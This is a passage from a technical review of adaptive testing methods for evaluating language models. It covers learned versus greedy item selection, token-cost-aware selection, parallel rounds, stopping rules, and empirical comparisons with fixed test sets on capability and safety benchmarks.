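The simulated bank had 150 items and covered five abilities, three of which were targets for measurement. Li and colleagues tested 500 simulated examinees and stopped each test when the variances for all three target abilities had fallen below 0.16. The learned policy needed 21.5 items on average, compared with 23.2 for greedy mutual information and between 25.7 and 34.0 for the other greedy rules. They restricted the greedy rules to the same three abilities as the learned policy.

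They also gave each examinee 50 items without stopping early. Adding up the squared errors they report for the three abilities gives:

| Items given | Greedy mutual information | Learned policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.616 | 0.736 | +19% |
| 20 | 0.377 | 0.348 | −8% |
| 30 | 0.289 | 0.280 | −3% |
| 40 | 0.253 | 0.247 | −2% |
| 50 | 0.225 | 0.226 | 0% |

After ten items, the learned policy had the larger error on all three abilities. By 20 items, close to the length at which its training tests usually ended, it had the smaller error. One would expect this from a policy that gives up some early accuracy to be more accurate later. With 500 examinees, however, the differences from 30 items onwards are too small to distinguish from chance, and even the 8% figure is uncertain.

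The second experiment used the real answers of 730 people to the 57 cognitive items. The learned policy needed 11.2 items to measure general ability to the required precision, compared with 12.6 for greedy mutual information. When Li and colleagues continued the tests instead of stopping them at that precision, the learned policy had 25% less squared error after 10 items but slightly more after 20, 30 and 40. So in both experiments, it did best near the test length it had been trained for. It saved the most items on a school test with 58 English and mathematics items, where it needed about 20 and greedy mutual information needed nearly 26.

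These results suggest that short-sightedness does much less harm in realistic banks than in the examples designed to expose it. In the 150-item simulation, an untrained policy that chose at random needed about 40 items. Compared with that policy, greedy mutual information saved about 90% as many items as the learned policy did. For an AI evaluation with 40 items from a large bank, a few per cent of extra error from greedy selection would matter less than the 6–17% that calibration errors added in Veldkamp and Verschoor's simulation. Planning saved more in the two banks with fewer than 60 items, perhaps because they contain fewer substitutes for a badly chosen item.

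The comparison does not isolate the effect of planning. Selecting items by mutual information targets total information, while the test ends when the largest variance is small enough, so a greedy rule that targeted the variances might have closed part of the gap. But the learned policy is only an approximation, and the best adaptive policy could need fewer than 21.5 items. Li and colleagues also prove that under some rewards, greedy selection gets at least half the reward of the best policy. The proof requires that an extra answer never increases the reward still to come. Their own reward does not meet this condition, because an extra answer usually reduces the number of items still needed.

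### Learned policies in other experiments

Shen and Huan (2021), in *Bayesian Sequential Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models*, train a policy differently, using two networks. One outputs the next experiment directly, and the other estimates the total reward that will follow. Training repeatedly adjusts the first network in the direction that raises the expected total, a method called policy gradient. On a problem with a known solution, the policy scored 0.775 (standard error 0.006), against an exact optimum of 0.783. Training took 24 seconds, compared with 837 for Huan and Marzouk's earlier planning method.

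Shen and Huan also returned to the vehicle that searches for the source of a chemical plume, with these average rewards over 10,000 simulated runs:

| Problem | Learned policy | Greedy | Optimised fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two measurements, source inactive during the first | 0.615 | 0.552 | not reported |
| Two measurements, rising wind | 1.344 | 1.178 | 1.264 |
| Four measurements, source size and strength also unknown | 3.435 | 3.057 | 2.856 |

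In the first problem, the greedy vehicle stays still because there is nothing to measure yet, while the learned policy uses the time to move towards a better position. The second problem has no penalty for movement, but the fixed plan beats the greedy policy because the vehicle can travel only a limited distance between measurements. With four measurements and more unknowns, feedback helps more than planning, and the greedy policy beats the fixed plan. The learned policy uses both feedback and planning and performs best each time, but an ordinary item bank has no equivalent of the limit on movement.

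For language models, *Active Evaluation Acquisition for Efficient LLM Benchmarking* (2024) describes a policy whose state is the list of prompts already run and their scores. It receives its final reward for predicting the scores on the remaining prompts, which the evaluator can check. Smaller rewards along the way make it easier to learn which choices helped. Deep CAT lacks such intermediate rewards, and Li and colleagues suggest adding them.

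### When the prior, the test length or the bank changes

A greedy rule recalculates its choice from the current posterior, but a trained network can only apply what it learned from simulated tests. In *Step-DAD*, Hedman, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to locate a hidden source, then drew the true locations from a different distribution from the one used in training. As the difference grew, the policy's information gain fell to almost zero. A new generation of much stronger models would be a similar change for an AI evaluator.

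Their remedy is to train the network further during the test. After some answers are in, the computer treats the current posterior as a new prior and refines the policy for the remaining questions. This kept the information gain above zero at every shift they tried. Refinement helped most just after the middle of the test, when there were enough answers to learn from and enough questions left to choose. About a minute of computation was enough for a clear improvement.

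Refinement was also valuable when the prior was right. Hedman and colleagues compared methods on two survey problems, with the following estimates of total information gained:

| Method | 20 choices between money now and money later | 10 comparisons of two baskets of goods |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Optimised fixed set | 2.5 | 9.3 |
| Greedy | 4.5 | 13.3 |
| Learned policy | 4.8 | 10.2 |
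| Learned policy, refined halfway | 6.7 | 13.9 |

The questions about money have two possible answers, like test items, and the greedy rule gained much less on them than the refined policy did. The gap is larger than in Li and colleagues' experiments, but the experimenter could set any amount and delay, so good planning could help far more than it can with a bank of fixed questions. In the second problem, the greedy rule did about as well as the refined policy, given the uncertainty in both figures, and beat the unrefined one. People answered on a sliding scale there, and many answers fell at its ends, which made the policy hard to train.

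A policy can also fail when the test is longer than the ones it was trained for. Hedman and colleagues trained the money policy for 20 questions, then used it in a 40-question survey. Over the last 24 questions it gained at most about 1.0, compared with at least 4.2 for a version refined after 8 and 16 answers.

Changes to the item bank cause a more basic problem, because Deep CAT's network has one output for each item and cannot choose an item that was not in the bank during training. Removing an item is easier, since the network already skips items that the examinee has answered, but its estimates may still be based on using that item later. Li and colleagues say that the policy needs retraining after substantial changes, and that the method may need further work for banks much larger than 150 items. An evaluator who often replaces leaked or outdated items would have to repeat the training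 each time, whereas greedy selection and replanning need only the new items' properties.

*Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (2026) describes IMBUE, a network whose policy can adjust to new information without retraining because it also receives data from earlier participants at the time of the test. The experiment simulated 30 yes-or-no responses to stimuli of varying intensity. With data from five earlier participants who resembled the new one, IMBUE had a smaller error than the other methods from the second response onwards, though its lead shrank towards the end. With data from five dissimilar participants, it did about as well as methods without such data.

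## Token costs, batches and stopping rules

In the earlier comparisons, every method used the same number of items, but items can differ greatly in cost. Krumdick and colleagues calculate that the average item in "buggy tables", a task from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, costs 60 times as much to run on GPT-4o as a question about world religions from the MMLU benchmark. Forty of the religion questions cost less than one average buggy-tables item, so a budget of 40 items is a poor guide to what a test will cost.

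### Dividing the gain by the cost

A simple correction is to rank items by

expected gain / expected tokens.

The gain can be the fall in posterior error or any other criterion. The evaluator can't know how many tokens a new model will use on an item, so Krumdick and colleagues estimate this from the average number of input and output tokens that earlier models used on it. In the worked step, item C lowered the summed variance by 0.534 and item A by 0.382. If C takes 3,000 tokens and A takes 500, C lowers the variance by 0.18 per thousand tokens and A by 0.76, so A comes first.

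On WILD, this rule cut the tokens needed to predict scores on unseen tasks from 141,000 to 22,000, at a mean error of 7%. Random selection needed almost 400,000. Without the term for token use, the rule often selected intermediate algebra problems and items from DROP, a reading benchmark with long passages. Adding the term moved both out of the ten most-used tasks, and tasks that use fewer tokens, such as MMLU Miscellaneous at about 120 tokens per answer, replaced them.

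Choosing items only by how few tokens they use worked much worse. Several tasks that use few tokens, including ARC and CommonsenseQA, were not among the ten most used even under the cost-aware rule, probably because their items give little information about ability.

The saving depends on predicting token use well. If a new model writes five times as many tokens on every item, the ranking of items stays the same. If it writes more only on hard items, the old averages underestimate how many tokens those items use. This problem is likely to be largest for reasoning models and long agent tasks, which the main WILD analysis leaves out. An evaluator could compare actual with predicted token counts during the test and correct the remaining predictions.

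The rule also measures a capability less precisely when all its items use many tokens. Suppose recall and coding are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1, and every item has a loading of 1 and a weight of 0.25. If a coding item uses 60 times as many tokens as a recall item, the rule selects 31 recall items before the first coding item. In a long test, it leaves coding with about √60, or 7.7, times the variance of recall. That is the right allocation for minimising the summed variance per token, but an evaluator who needs a good estimate of coding should give coding more weight in that sum.

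Nguyen and Xu (2016) saw a similar problem in *Adaptive Maximization of Pointwise Submodular Functions With Budget Constraint* when choosing which texts to label for training a classifier. When costs were unrelated to the texts' classes, dividing by cost raised the score on their first dataset from 85.6 to 93.9 out of 100. When all the texts of one class were expensive, it lowered the score from 85.0 to 63.0, below the 80.7 from random selection, because the rule favoured the cheap class.

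### When the ratio rule fails

Suppose an evaluator with a budget of 10 can choose between two items. The first has a gain of 1.1 and a cost of 1, and the second has a gain of 10 and a cost of 10. The rule selects the first because its ratio of gain to cost is 1.1, compared with 1 for the second. The remaining budget of 9 is too small for the second item, so the test ends with a gain of 1.1 instead of 10. Nguyen and Xu show that the loss from this mistake can be arbitrarily large.

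Choosing items by gain alone can do just as badly. With a budget of 40, it would select one item with a gain of 2 and a cost of 40 instead of 40 items that each have a gain of 1 and a cost of 1.

The standard safeguard for a fixed test set is to build a set with the ratio rule, find the single most valuable item that fits the budget, and keep whichever is better. In the first example, this check recovers the large item. Baliga, Xie and Byju (2026) prove in *Greedy+Singleton for knapsack-constrained monotone submodular maximization* that if gains have diminishing returns, this procedure achieves at least 42.9% of the best possible value, and that no higher guarantee is possible for it. In their worst case, the best set contains two large items that each use about 46% of the budget. Many small items each duplicate a small part of the large ones at a slightly better ratio, so the rule keeps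 adding small items until neither large one fits.

When the item with the best ratio doesn't fit in the remaining budget, the evaluator should skip it and continue, because stopping there lowers the guarantee to 35.8%. A variant called Greedy+Max guarantees 50%. After each step of the ratio rule, it tries adding the best single item that still fits, and it keeps the best set found this way.

The danger is small when every item uses few tokens relative to the budget. If no item uses more than 10% of the budget, the ratio rule alone achieves at least 59% of the best value. Short questions usually meet this condition, but a test that includes a few long agent tasks may not. Like the earlier guarantees, these percentages hold for information about all the abilities, not for squared error.

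An adaptive test can't use the safeguard in the same way, because the evaluator has already spent tokens on one plan's items before finding out whether another plan would have been better. Nguyen and Xu propose spending half the budget with the ratio rule and half with a rule that ignores how many tokens each item uses. This guarantees about 32% of the best worst-case result achievable with half the budget. But in the example with a budget of 10, neither half is enough for the large item. It would be more practical to compare plans with and without the large items before the test starts, and to set tokens aside for any worth including.

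### Running items in parallel

Waiting for answers also slows testing. Sixty agent tasks of 20 minutes each take 20 hours if run one at a time, but 80 minutes if run in four rounds of 15 parallel tasks. Each round lasts as long as its slowest task, so if half the tasks took 10 minutes and half took 30, the four rounds would take about two hours.

The evaluator chooses all the items in a round before seeing any of their answers, so the round is a small fixed test set. Taking the 15 items with the best individual scores would often select near-duplicates. Suppose reasoning and coding are uncorrelated, each with variance 1, and three items are available, all with p = 0.5. Two load 1.5 on reasoning, and each alone would lower the summed variance by 0.36. The third loads 1.2 on coding and would lower it by 0.26. The two reasoning items have the best individual scores, but together they lower the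 variance by only 0.53, compared with 0.62 for one reasoning item and the coding item.

To avoid duplicates, the evaluator can build the round as follows:

1. Choose the best single item.
2. Update the covariance matrix as if the model had already answered it, which the normal approximation allows without knowing the answer.
3. Choose the next item using the updated matrix, and repeat until the round is full.
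4. Try swaps with items outside the round.

These calculations should average over draws from the posterior. If they use only the current estimate, all 15 items are likely to have about the same difficulty, which is risky in the first round, when the model's level is still uncertain.

Jagalur-Mohan and Marzouk study the simpler method of adding up separate gains and report that it often gives excellent designs. It needs less computation, but that matters little when each round takes 20 minutes. An evaluator who already replans after each answer can also run 15 items from the current plan before replanning.

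### How few rounds are enough

A rough calculation shows why a few rounds can keep most of the benefit of adapting. Suppose a test measures one ability whose prior has a standard deviation of 3, and all items have a loading of 1. The first round spreads its difficulties evenly over 12 units, and later rounds match their items to the current estimate. For a model in the middle of the range, the normal approximation gives:

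| Schedule for 60 tasks of 20 minutes | Time | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One round of 60 | 20 minutes | 0.44 |
| Two rounds of 30 | 40 minutes | 0.32 |
| Four rounds of 15 | 80 minutes | 0.29 |
| Six rounds of 10 | 2 hours | 0.28 |
| One at a time | 20 hours | 0.27 |

The first 15 answers estimate the model's ability to within about 0.86 units. Items matched to that estimate give 86% as much information as perfectly matched ones, so updating the estimate more often adds little. A small first round also helps, since 10 items followed by 50 give a standard error of 0.30, lower than two rounds of 30 give in the same 40 minutes. A test of several capabilities might need more rounds, especially if some items become useful only after others.

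Experiments on related problems also suggest that a few rounds are enough. Ghuge, Gupta and Nagarajan (2021), in *The Power of Adaptivity for Stochastic Submodular Cover*, studied the cost of reaching a goal with tests whose results are uncertain. In one experiment on identifying which of about 400 or 10,000 possibilities was true, about six rounds did as well as choosing tests one at a time. But the method runs each round's tests in a fixed order and may stop partway through. Running them in parallel instead takes about twice as many rounds or raises the cost.

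Adding a second round can save far more steps than adding any later one. Suppose a prize is in one of 1,024 boxes, and ten tests each reveal one binary digit of the box's number. Someone who must fix the order in advance opens about 512 boxes on average. With two rounds, they run the ten tests first and then open the right box, which takes 11 steps. For harder constructed examples, Ghuge and colleagues prove that using only r rounds can increase the amount of testing by a factor that grows roughly as s^(1/r), where s is the number of possibilities. For 10,000 possibilities, that factor is 100 with two rounds and 10 with four. *Stochastic Submodular Cover with Limited Adaptivity* (2018) proves a similar pattern for tests with independent results.

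General guarantees are less useful for a test of 40 items. *Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity* (2019) proves that, when choosing k items from n, a number of rounds proportional to log n × log k is enough to get close to 63% of the best fully sequential result. For 40 items from a bank of 500, that product is already about 23. *Partial-Adaptive Submodular Maximization* (2021) extends this kind of result to items with different costs by choosing at random between the batched policy and a single item. Both results require adaptive submodularity, which information about ability generally lacks.

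Psychologists have long used rounds in multistage tests. Everyone usually starts with the same items, and their results determine which prepared module comes next. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) study such tests for several abilities in *Influence of Intersectional Routing Modules between Dimensions on Measurement Precision*. In *Comparison of Multistage Tests With Computerized Adaptive and Paper-and-Pencil Tests*, Rotou, Patsula and Steffen found that multistage tests were more reliable than paper tests of the same length when items differed in discrimination. Yiğiter and Doğan cite two 1999 studies in which adapting after every item was more precise than multistage testing.

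### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of items or tokens. It makes token use predictable, but some models will get more items than necessary and others too few.

Another rule stops when the variance of every capability falls below a target, such as the 0.16 that Li and colleagues used to train their policy. With one capability, a starting variance of 1 and item loadings of 1, this takes 21 items if they are perfectly matched to the model. It takes 58 if the model is so strong that it solves even the hardest items 90% of the time, so the test also needs a maximum length. Once a capability has reached its target, the evaluator can reduce its weight in the selection criterion, though not to zero if that capability still affects other answers.

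When the purpose is to compare models, the test can stop once their scores are clearly separated. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, use this rule to rank several models on a single ability. They calculate the probability that model i is better than model j as

Φ((θ̂ᵢ − θ̂ⱼ) / √(SEᵢ² + SEⱼ²)),

where SE is the standard error and Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. If two estimates differ by 1 and both standard errors are 0.3, the probability is 0.99. Testing stops when this probability is above 97.5% or below 2.5% for every pair of neighbours in the ranking, or when the budget runs out. Halving the gap between two models roughly quadruples the number of items needed. With perfectly matched items and no prior, a gap of 1 takes about 31 items per model and a gap of 0.5 about 123.

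For a pair that is still uncertain, an item given to either model helps. Balkır and colleagues choose the model with the largest

SE² / ((items already given + 1) × cost per item),

so the cheaper model usually gets more items.

They compared this method with a fixed-length test that gave every model in a group as many items as the most-tested one. The adaptive method used 32% fewer items and cost 39% less, but its rank correlation with the full evaluation was slightly lower (0.75 against 0.78). However, they capped the budget at the equivalent of 20 items per model, and the separation rule would usually have needed 30 to 100. On average, 51% of pairs still could not be separated. Much of the saving therefore came from dividing a limited budget unevenly between models rather than from reaching the desired confidence early.

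A further option is to stop when more testing is no longer worth its cost. Xie, He and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices*, apply this idea to choosing the best combination of model, prompt and settings. For each candidate, they solve a version of the Bellman equation,

V(now) = max{α, −cost + E[V(after the next batch)]},

where α is the score available from an alternative. The candidate's Gittins index is the smallest α at which it would be better to stop testing that candidate. The index is high for candidates that look good, are still uncertain or are cheap to test. The evaluator always tests the candidate with the highest index, and stops when that candidate has already completed the whole benchmark. With a suitable exchange rate between cost and score, this typically happened after 1–10% of the cost of testing everything.

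An evaluator could stop testing when no item's expected gain justifies its cost. This can end the test too soon if some items help only in combination, like the formatting items in the earlier example. Comparing the expected gain from a whole round with the cost of that round reduces this risk.

### How stopping early affects the reported error

If the item response model and the prior are correct, the posterior remains valid whatever the stopping rule. The decision to stop depends only on answers the posterior already includes, so it adds no information about ability. The reported variance equals the squared error when both are averaged over the AI models that the prior describes.

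A stopping rule that depends on the answers so far can bias a raw percentage score. Suppose a model solves half of all items, and the evaluator stops after the first right answer or after two items, whichever comes first. The score is 100% half the time, 50% a quarter of the time and 0% a quarter of the time. The average score is 62.5%, although the true rate is 50%.

Repeated significance tests also produce too many false differences. For two equally able models, a single test at the 5% level wrongly finds a difference 5% of the time. If the evaluator tests after each of four equal rounds and stops at the first significant result, the rate rises to about 13%. A posterior probability avoids this problem only if the prior reflects how close the models are likely to be. Balkır and colleagues start with a very wide prior, which could make their method overconfident when models are close in ability.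 In their experiments, however, 99% of the method's confident orderings were correct.

Their confidence level also applies to each pair separately. With five models there are four neighbouring pairs, and they calculate that the chance of at least one wrong ordering can reach about 18%. Stricter thresholds would control this risk, but they warn that the extra items required could cancel much of the saving.

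Calibration errors do more harm when they affect the test's length. Suppose the estimated information from the selected items is 30% too high, as in some of Olea and colleagues' simulations. In a fixed-length test, the reported error is then too small, but the length is unaffected. A test that stops at a reported variance of 0.16 ends about 23% too early, with a true variance of about 0.21 if the prior contributes little. A minimum length prevents only the most premature stops.

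The evaluator can measure these effects in advance by simulating the whole procedure, including the stopping rule, on models with known abilities. The simulation should generate answers using item properties that differ from the calibrated ones by realistic errors. If the true squared error exceeds the reported one, the evaluator can tighten the stopping threshold until the test reaches the intended accuracy.

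## Measured comparisons of adaptive and fixed tests

The measured advantage of adaptive tests depends heavily on what researchers compare them with. A random set is much easier to beat than an optimised fixed set. Comparing an adaptive test with the whole benchmark shows only that a short test can replace a long one, which a short fixed test might also do. The result also depends on which measure of capability researchers treat as the true one.

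### Tests for people

Segall and Luecht reported the best-known savings from adaptive tests of several correlated abilities. In Segall's simulations, one adaptive test of nine subjects needed a third fewer items than nine separate adaptive tests. Luecht (1996), in *Multidimensional Computerized Adaptive Testing in a Certification or Licensure Context*, found that a joint adaptive test needed 25% to 40% fewer items than separate ones for professional exams that must cover prescribed content and report several subscores. Both compared adaptive tests with other adaptive tests, so the savings come from using the correlations between abilities, and a fixed test can use those correlations too.

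In Lord's 1975 simulation, a conventional fixed test needed 50 items to match a 25-item adaptive test. The simulation measured one verbal ability over a broad range of levels, which favours adaptive tests.

In *Efficiency of static and computer adaptive short forms compared to full-length measures of depressive symptoms*, Choi, Reise, Pilkonis and colleagues (2010) compared an adaptive test with stronger alternatives, including fixed short forms built in several ways. They used a bank of 28 questions about depression, estimated a single trait, and treated the score on the whole bank as the true value. The adaptive test beat the short forms on almost every measure, but only marginally, and a two-stage test came very close to it. The question format probably explains part of the small margin. Each question has five possible answers, from "never" to "always", so it can separate mild from moderate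 symptoms as well as moderate from severe ones. Matching questions to the person therefore helps less than it does with right-or-wrong questions.

### How the language model studies were set up

| Study | Adaptive test compared with | What counted as the truth | Abilities estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krumdick and colleagues | Random sets, fixed sets chosen in several ways, regression | Success rates on held-out items from 112 other tasks | Three |
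| Li and colleagues (ATLAS) | Random sets, published fixed sets | Ability and accuracy on the whole item bank | One per benchmark |
| Hofmann and colleagues | Random sets, published fixed sets | Rank on a second benchmark | One per benchmark |
| Balkır and colleagues | Random sets, fixed sets of discriminating items | Ranking on the full dataset | One per dataset and metric |
| *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* | Random sets, optimised fixed sets | Ranking on the full benchmark | One per benchmark |
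| Zheng and colleagues | Random sets of the same length | Ability estimated from the full item bank | One |

Only Krumdick and colleagues estimated several abilities together, so the other studies can show whether matching difficulty helps, but not whether greedy selection balances several capabilities well.

The main measure of success for both ATLAS and the medical test of Zheng and colleagues comes from the same item response model used to choose the items. Suppose a bank has 1,000 items of equal difficulty, and calibration gives 40 of them a discrimination of 3 and the rest 0.5. Information grows with the square of discrimination, so for an AI model whose ability matches the items' difficulty, those 40 items carry 60% of the bank's information. An adaptive test of those 40 items will agree closely with the whole-bank estimate, even if their high discriminations are calibration errors.

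### Predicting success on 112 unseen tasks

The experiment by Krumdick and colleagues comes closest to the problem of measuring several capabilities with few items. Each method chose items from 16 tasks and predicted a new model's success rates on 112 other tasks. With three abilities and V-optimality, the adaptive test had a mean error below 7 percentage points after 16 items and below 6 after 128.

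No method could choose any of the items that determined the true scores. Krumdick and colleagues point out that many studies of shortened benchmarks lack this safeguard, because they treat the score on the whole benchmark, including the test items, as the true score. Because of this overlap, a model's score on 63 out of 100 items would have a correlation of √0.63, or 0.79, with its score on all 100 even if every answer were a coin toss.

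Adaptive selection was more accurate than static selection at all but the largest budgets, both with three abilities and with one. Krumdick and colleagues graph the gap without stating its size, but their other results allow a rough estimate of how large it could be. Suppose the squared error is the sum of a constant and a part inversely proportional to the number of items. Errors of 7 points after 16 items and 6 after 128 then imply that an error of about 5.8 points would remain however long the test was, presumably because the unseen tasks also depend on skills outside the three abilities. If a fixed set needed twice as many items to be equally precise, its error would be 8.0 points instead of 7 with 16 items, but only about 6.2 instead of 6 with 128. Adaptive selection could therefore be worthwhile in a very short test, but its advantage would nearly disappear in a test of a hundred items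 or more.

The fixed sets may also have been weaker than necessary. For the one-ability version, Krumdick and colleagues chose the items that were most informative for a model of median ability. Such a set has few items that are informative for very weak or very strong models, and WILD includes both. A set chosen to work well on average across the whole ability range would probably have performed closer to the adaptive test.

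Krumdick and colleagues tried simpler ways of choosing a fixed set. They took equal numbers of items from each task, or grouped similar items and took a representative of each group. These methods beat random selection only for sets of fewer than about 64 items.

With 1,024 items, the most accurate method was a regression that predicted each task's score directly from the answers to a fixed set, without estimating abilities. It overtook static V-optimal selection at this length. With so many answers, random variation matters little, and most of the remaining error comes from describing every task with the same three abilities. A regression avoids that restriction because it has a separate formula for each task. But the evaluator must know in advance which tasks to predict and have earlier models' scores on them. Regression was also among the worst methods in Zhang, Dorner and Hardt's experiment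 when the new models were stronger than the old ones.

After only 16 items, the three-ability version was about as accurate overall as the one-ability version, though it was better on mathematics and worse on SQuAD, a reading benchmark. After 128 items, it had the smaller error on every task. The table shows mean errors, in percentage points, for predicting new items from a single task that the test had already sampled. The extra abilities hardly mattered for these predictions. Each method used its best way of selecting items.

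| Method | 16 items | 128 items |
|---|---|---|
| Three abilities | 5.46 | 3.38 |
| One ability | 5.39 | 3.41 |
| Regression | 6.33 | 3.74 |
| Average score, adjusted towards earlier models' average | 8.52 | 4.11 |

At 128 items, all four methods are approaching the limit of what this experiment can measure. The true scores come from only 128 held-out items per task, so even estimates based on the exact success probabilities would be off by roughly 2 to 3 points.

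In a small follow-up, Krumdick and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on eight tasks and predicted its results on eight others. The predictions were not noticeably worse with reasoning switched on, but results from a single model are weak evidence.

### ATLAS and the choice of yardstick

Li and colleagues tested ATLAS on five benchmarks. They estimated one ability per benchmark and used between 3,467 and 4,680 models for calibration. The best-known result is for HellaSwag, which asks a model to pick the most plausible continuation of a short passage. ATLAS used an average of 41 of the 5,600 items in the HellaSwag bank, and its ability estimates differed from the whole-bank estimates by an average of 0.157, on a scale where 1 is roughly one standard deviation.

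They also used the estimates to predict each model's percentage of correct answers on the whole bank. This is a more independent check, because the true percentage does not depend on the item response model. The table compares ATLAS at its strictest precision setting with random sets of 100 items.

| Benchmark | Items in ATLAS | Ability error: ATLAS | Ability error: random | Accuracy error: ATLAS | Accuracy error: random |
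|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 2.0 points | 2.4 points |
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 2.3 points | 2.1 points |
| WinoGrande | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 4.8 points | 4.9 points |
| GSM8K | 70 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 3.9 points | 2.6 points |
| ARC | 89 | 0.084 | 0.183 | 3.2 points | 2.9 points |

Whether ATLAS or the random sets look better depends on whether error is measured in ability or accuracy. ATLAS estimated ability at least as well as the random sets on all five benchmarks, but it estimated accuracy less well on three. On ARC, its ability error was less than half that of the random sets, while its accuracy error was slightly larger.

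However, ATLAS used fewer items than the random sets. If the error of a random set is inversely proportional to the square root of its length, random sets as short as the ATLAS tests would have had accuracy errors of about 3.7 points on HellaSwag, 3.0 on TruthfulQA and 5.9 on WinoGrande, all clearly worse than ATLAS. On ARC, the two errors would be about equal. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the random set would still have a smaller error, 3.1 points against 3.9 for ATLAS.

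Li and colleagues summarise the trade-off with an efficiency score, which multiplies a method's error relative to 100 random items by its number of items relative to 100. Lower scores are better, which favours short tests however the items are chosen. A random set of 25 items would have about twice the error of a random set of 100 but only a quarter as many items, so it would score about 0.5 instead of 1. The low scores for ATLAS, between 0.2 and 0.7 on most benchmarks, are therefore partly due to stopping early.

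The comparison with fixed sets is also hard to interpret. Li and colleagues used sets from two earlier projects, tinyBenchmarks and metabench, which had selected their items for other purposes and with other calibration data. On HellaSwag, one of the metabench sets had an ability error of 1.570, whereas rating every model as average, without looking at its answers, would give an error of only about 0.8. This suggests that the set did not fit the ATLAS item bank, and it is weak evidence about fixed tests in general. On GSM8K, both metabench sets estimated ability and accuracy better than ATLAS, but they had more than three times as many items. Li and colleagues did not build an optimised fixed set from their own item properties, which would have been the fairest comparison.

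### Following a model through training

Hofmann and colleagues tested an adaptive method, Fluid Benchmarking, on 61 to 94 saved versions of each of six language models, from early in training to the end. They judged a test drawn from one benchmark by how well it predicted a model's rank on another benchmark that measures the same kind of ability. For example, they compared ranks on ARC Challenge with ranks on MMLU, both of which test knowledge and reasoning. They ranked models on the second benchmark by plain accuracy, so the item response model did not affect the ranks being predicted.

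The experiment also separates the effect of scoring from that of item selection. The table shows the average number of places between the predicted and true ranks, so lower is better.

| Items | Random items, percentage correct | Random items, item response model | Adaptive items, item response model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
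| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

With 10 items, better scoring accounts for about 60% of the total improvement and adaptive selection for 40%. With 100 items, scoring accounts for 77%, and by 500 items adaptive selection adds almost nothing. Scoring also explains why 50 adaptively selected items predicted ranks slightly better than the percentage correct on the entire benchmark did (an error of 8.8 places against 9.1). With the same scoring, 500 random items also predicted ranks better than that percentage did.

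Well-chosen fixed sets came close to adaptive tests on this measure. The metabench sets, which average 143 items, were off by 8.7 places, compared with 8.6 for adaptive tests of the same length. The tinyBenchmarks sets, with 100 items, were off by 9.8 places, compared with 8.7.

The adaptive tests had a much larger advantage in how steadily scores changed from one saved version of a model to the next. Hofmann and colleagues add up the sizes of all the changes, up and down, and divide by the change between the first and last versions. This ratio was 5.5 for the adaptive tests and 17.9 for metabench. Adaptive testing suits this setting because a model answers almost at random early in training and may later solve most of the benchmark.

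However, this measure of steadiness does not test accuracy. A score that rose by the same amount at every step would get a nearly perfect result even if the true ability had fallen. Hofmann and colleagues found a similar problem when they fitted one ability to all six benchmarks. One of their language models, Amber-6.7B, became less truthful during training, but its estimated ability on TruthfulQA rose. The single-ability model had given most weight to the TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend.

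Adaptive selection also picked fewer mislabelled questions than random selection, with an average of 0.01 per 100-item MMLU test compared with 0.75. An optimised fixed set should get most of this benefit, because it also favours items with high discrimination.

### Against fixed sets of discriminating items

Balkır and colleagues compared their adaptive method with an informed fixed set, using the same amount of testing for each. Their tasks, such as summarising and translating, are scored on a continuous scale. They tested nine combinations of dataset and scoring method, with 21 language models. Each time, they held out four models and tried to recover the full dataset's ranking.

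The adaptive method used about 22 items per model, or 2% of the full evaluation. Its average rank correlation with the full ranking was 0.75, compared with 0.62 for random items and 0.71 for the fixed set. Four models form six pairs, so on average the adaptive method put 0.75 pairs in the wrong order, random items 1.14 and the fixed set 0.87. The adaptive method was best on four of the nine combinations, the fixed set on four and random selection on one. With only five groups of held-out models, the difference between 0.75 and 0.71 is too small to distinguish from chance.

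The two leading methods also relied on different properties of the items. The adaptive method assumed that all items discriminate equally well and chose them by difficulty. The fixed set consisted of the items whose scores agreed best with the models' overall results, and it was not designed to cover a range of difficulties. A fixed or adaptive method that used both properties might have beaten both of these methods.

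Balkır and colleagues then calibrated the items on three companies' models and ranked three models from other families. The adaptive method's average correlation was 0.76, compared with 0.63 for the fixed set and 0.58 for random items. They conclude that the fixed set is more brittle, because it put the new models in roughly the reverse order on TruthfulQA, with correlations of −0.27 and −0.33. This result is a reason to be cautious about relying on old discrimination estimates. But the adaptive method's whole lead comes from TruthfulQA. On the other seven combinations, the fixed set averaged 0.90 and the adaptive method 0.78. The true order on TruthfulQA may also be uncertain, since 47% to 73% of TruthfulQA pairs in the main experiment were statistically tied even on the full dataset.

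The 2% figure leaves out calibration. Balkır and colleagues estimate that an evaluator has to test about 70 models on a dataset before the savings exceed the resources used to calibrate it. A fixed set that depends on calibration requires similar resources at the start, but a random set requires no calibration.

### Safety benchmarks

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* contains the most direct comparison of adaptive tests with optimised fixed sets on right-or-wrong items. It covers six safety benchmarks, with a single ability for each. The optimised set was built by adding items greedily, without later swaps. The table shows how closely each method's ranking of ten held-out models correlates with their ranking on the full benchmark, averaged over 70 to 100 random splits of the models.

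| Benchmark | Items | Adaptive | Optimised fixed set | Random set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 38 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| HarmBench | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 20 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 51 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 78 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 68 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
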